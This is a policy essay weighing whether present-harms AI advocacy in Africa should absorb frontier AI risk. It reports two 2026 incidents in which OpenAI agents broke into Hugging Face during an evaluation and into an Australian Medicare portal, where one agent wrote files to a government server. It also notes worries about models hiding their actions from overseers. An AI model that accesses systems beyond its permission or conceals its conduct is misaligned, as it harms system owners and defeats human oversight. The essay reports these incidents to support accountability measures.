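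Her illustration is set in 2040. Deepfakes have destroyed trust in the news, hackers get in through household devices, surveillance has silenced critics and automation has eliminated many jobs. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer believe official messages, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

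Accumulated damage could matter because it can weaken several protections at once. Suppose a country has three protections against a large cyberattack: backup power, news that people trust, and banks with enough reserves. If each fails in 10% of attacks, independently of the others, all three fail in one attack in 1,000. If years of lesser harms raise each failure rate to 30%, all three fail in 27 attacks in 1,000. Tripling each failure rate therefore makes losing all three protections 27 times as likely.

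Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, as the spread of Covid-19 showed. But most economies recovered from the pandemic, which weakens it as evidence. She acknowledges that researchers still need ways to measure how AI harms combine and to identify the critical thresholds. Her scenario shows that such a collapse is conceivable but does not establish how likely it is.

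The theory still weakens one reason for keeping the two agendas apart. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to warn about AI, said in 2023 that unlike his own worries, those of Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of biased AI, were not "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, some of the harms that worry Gebru could also be existentially serious.

She proposes central oversight of the most advanced systems, similar to controls on nuclear technology, alongside a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find. A labour inspectorate or an election commission could join that network without expertise in superintelligence. The African Observatory's submission to the UN similarly calls for building resilience into society as well as into AI systems, including through stronger versions of traditional crisis-response plans, which are useful whatever causes the emergency.

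Campaigners should be careful about relying on this theory, however. If present harms matter because they may end in catastrophe, Bismillah Bee's lost ration card hardly matters, since it probably adds nothing to the risk of global collapse. Kasirzadeh herself accepts that not all social risks have existential implications.

### Two incidents in 2026

Groups can support the same legal tools without agreeing on any theory. The five coalitions want incident reporting, audits, liability along the AI value chain, and a precautionary approach to developing AI as well as using it. Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) help show what these tools would cover.

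A definition of safety that centres on deployment and affected communities is hard to apply to the incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in an evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No ministry had bought these agents for public use, and there was no community of users to consult. An impact assessment required before deployment might not have started yet.

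Another part of the agenda can take in frontier risk more easily, because campaigners for data workers already count harm that occurs while a company is still building a system. A break-in during a test is another example of such harm. A law could require an assessment as soon as a system can reach other people's computers, whether or not anyone has bought it.

The other incident fits the coalitions' demands more closely. An OpenAI agent researching healthcare costs got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health-insurance system. It reached public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI told the Australian government only months later, and *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was angry about the delay. The coalitions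 want international cooperation on liability for foreign companies like OpenAI, and the African Observatory wants a global framework for redress because AI harms cross borders.

The damage appears to have been limited. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), neither side had found evidence that the agent saw patients' records, although Albanese said it had also written files to a government server.

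Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian, dates the breach to 18 June. OpenAI found it in mid-August and emailed the government on 10 September. A duty to report at once would have removed roughly the last four weeks of delay, but not the first eight, when OpenAI had not yet noticed anything. Shortening that earlier period requires a company to monitor its agents while they work, which is a problem for frontier safety researchers.

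Australia's response also took time. Its agency waited until 15 September to tell the national cyber-intelligence service and until 22 September to ask OpenAI for details. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes delays and worries in officials' emails and texts. A right to be told about a breach is less useful to a government without staff to respond to it, and a health ministry with two computer specialists would probably have found responding harder than Australia did.

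OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity, so it may also have begun inside the company. If so, a law that covered only products on sale would have missed both cases.

Liability would give developers a reason to prevent such incidents. But a company worth $500 billion cannot pay for a pandemic that costs $10 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit is too weak where the possible damage is greatest. The coalitions accept that accountability after the harm is not enough. Even under a precautionary rule, officials would still have to decide how much evidence of danger justifies stopping a model that might also help a clinic.

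### What does not fit

Loss of control is the hardest frontier risk to fit into the present-harms agenda. The coalitions warn that agents working across many apps and devices make harm more likely, and they want an accountable person in every decision process. Frontier researchers also worry about a model that hides what it is doing or acts too fast for that person to stop it. A nurse responsible for an agent can do little if she loses her connection to it. Ireri and colleagues point out that relying on human intervention is often unsafe where power and internet connections fail, so they prefer systems designed to fail safely when nobody is in control.

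A model is misaligned when it pursues something other than what people intended. The same researchers concluded that Africa does not face its own form of misalignment. The mathematics of training is the same in Lagos and London, and developers in both cities use the same basic model designs. African languages and conditions may expose faults that tests elsewhere missed, but the faults are not specific to Africa. Local knowledge, the great strength of the present-harms groups, is therefore much more useful for finding misalignment than for fixing it.

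A combined agenda also gives a government no order of priority. Suppose a ministry can afford only one of two projects over the next ten years. Improving the system for welfare appeals would save 100 lives. Preparing for an AI-assisted epidemic would save 100,000 of the 1 million people it would otherwise kill, but only if the epidemic came. Preparation saves one life on average if the chance of the epidemic is one in 100,000, and 1,000 lives if the chance is one in 100. The two projects save the same number on average if the chance is one in 1,000, and nobody can estimate it precisely enough to know whether it is higher or lower than that.

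Frontier testing can also be expensive. Ireri and colleagues estimate that computers for running the largest open models cost $40,000 to $300,000 or more, even refurbished. They suggest using small models for most of the work and paying for large ones only in difficult cases. A ministry could also choose measures that help with both present harms and frontier risks. For example, laboratories that detect outbreaks quickly would be useful against both ordinary and engineered diseases.

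### Critics who reject the merger

Some critics would object to adding frontier risks to the agenda even if every one of them fitted. In 2024, Gebru, who was born in Ethiopia, and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the race to build artificial general intelligence to a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics. They also argued that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because it has no defined purpose to test it against. On this view, a rights group that helps make such systems safe makes a project it should oppose look respectable.

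Kasirzadeh describes a related distrust. Many prominent writers on existential risk belong to movements such as effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, or longtermism, which gives great weight to future generations. Some people who study present harms find these movements' views objectionable or irrelevant.

Their objection is a good reason to ask who funds frontier research in Africa and who chooses its questions, but a weaker reason to leave the subject alone. A group can oppose building frontier AI systems and still want its government to find out when one breaks into a hospital's computers. The organisations that called for a moratorium on frontier AI in September took frontier risk seriously without supporting the companies' plans.

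### Can frontier bodies take in present harms?

The two agendas could also merge if safety institutes took on present harms. Their methods are best suited to language failures, because a tester can count wrong medical translations, and the institutes have already begun this kind of testing. They are poorly suited to surveillance and data work, because a model's score doesn't show whom the police search for or how the labellers were treated.

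Institutes could learn more by studying people as well as models. For example, a team could watch 200 nurses use a chatbot for a month, including during power cuts, count the wrong treatments and record whether patients had any way to complain. Ireri and colleagues note that Inspect, free software from the British institute, already lets researchers vary the language and conditions of a test. But they warn that a test in a stable artificial setting can miss failures that occur when data or other resources suddenly run short.

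The five coalitions want benchmarks based on human-rights law instead of the vendors' own measures. They also want minimum levels of performance for each demographic group in clinics, courts and welfare offices. Even these demands could become a purely numerical test. A welfare system that wrongly refused 1% of women and 1% of men might pass, even if the people it refused could not appeal.

An institute could guard against this by publishing, beside every score, who can stop the system and who must compensate the people it harms. It should also tell buyers when nobody has that power or duty. It could then send its findings to bodies with powers it lacks, such as labour inspectors, data-protection authorities and ombudsmen like the one in Kenya's health-premium case.
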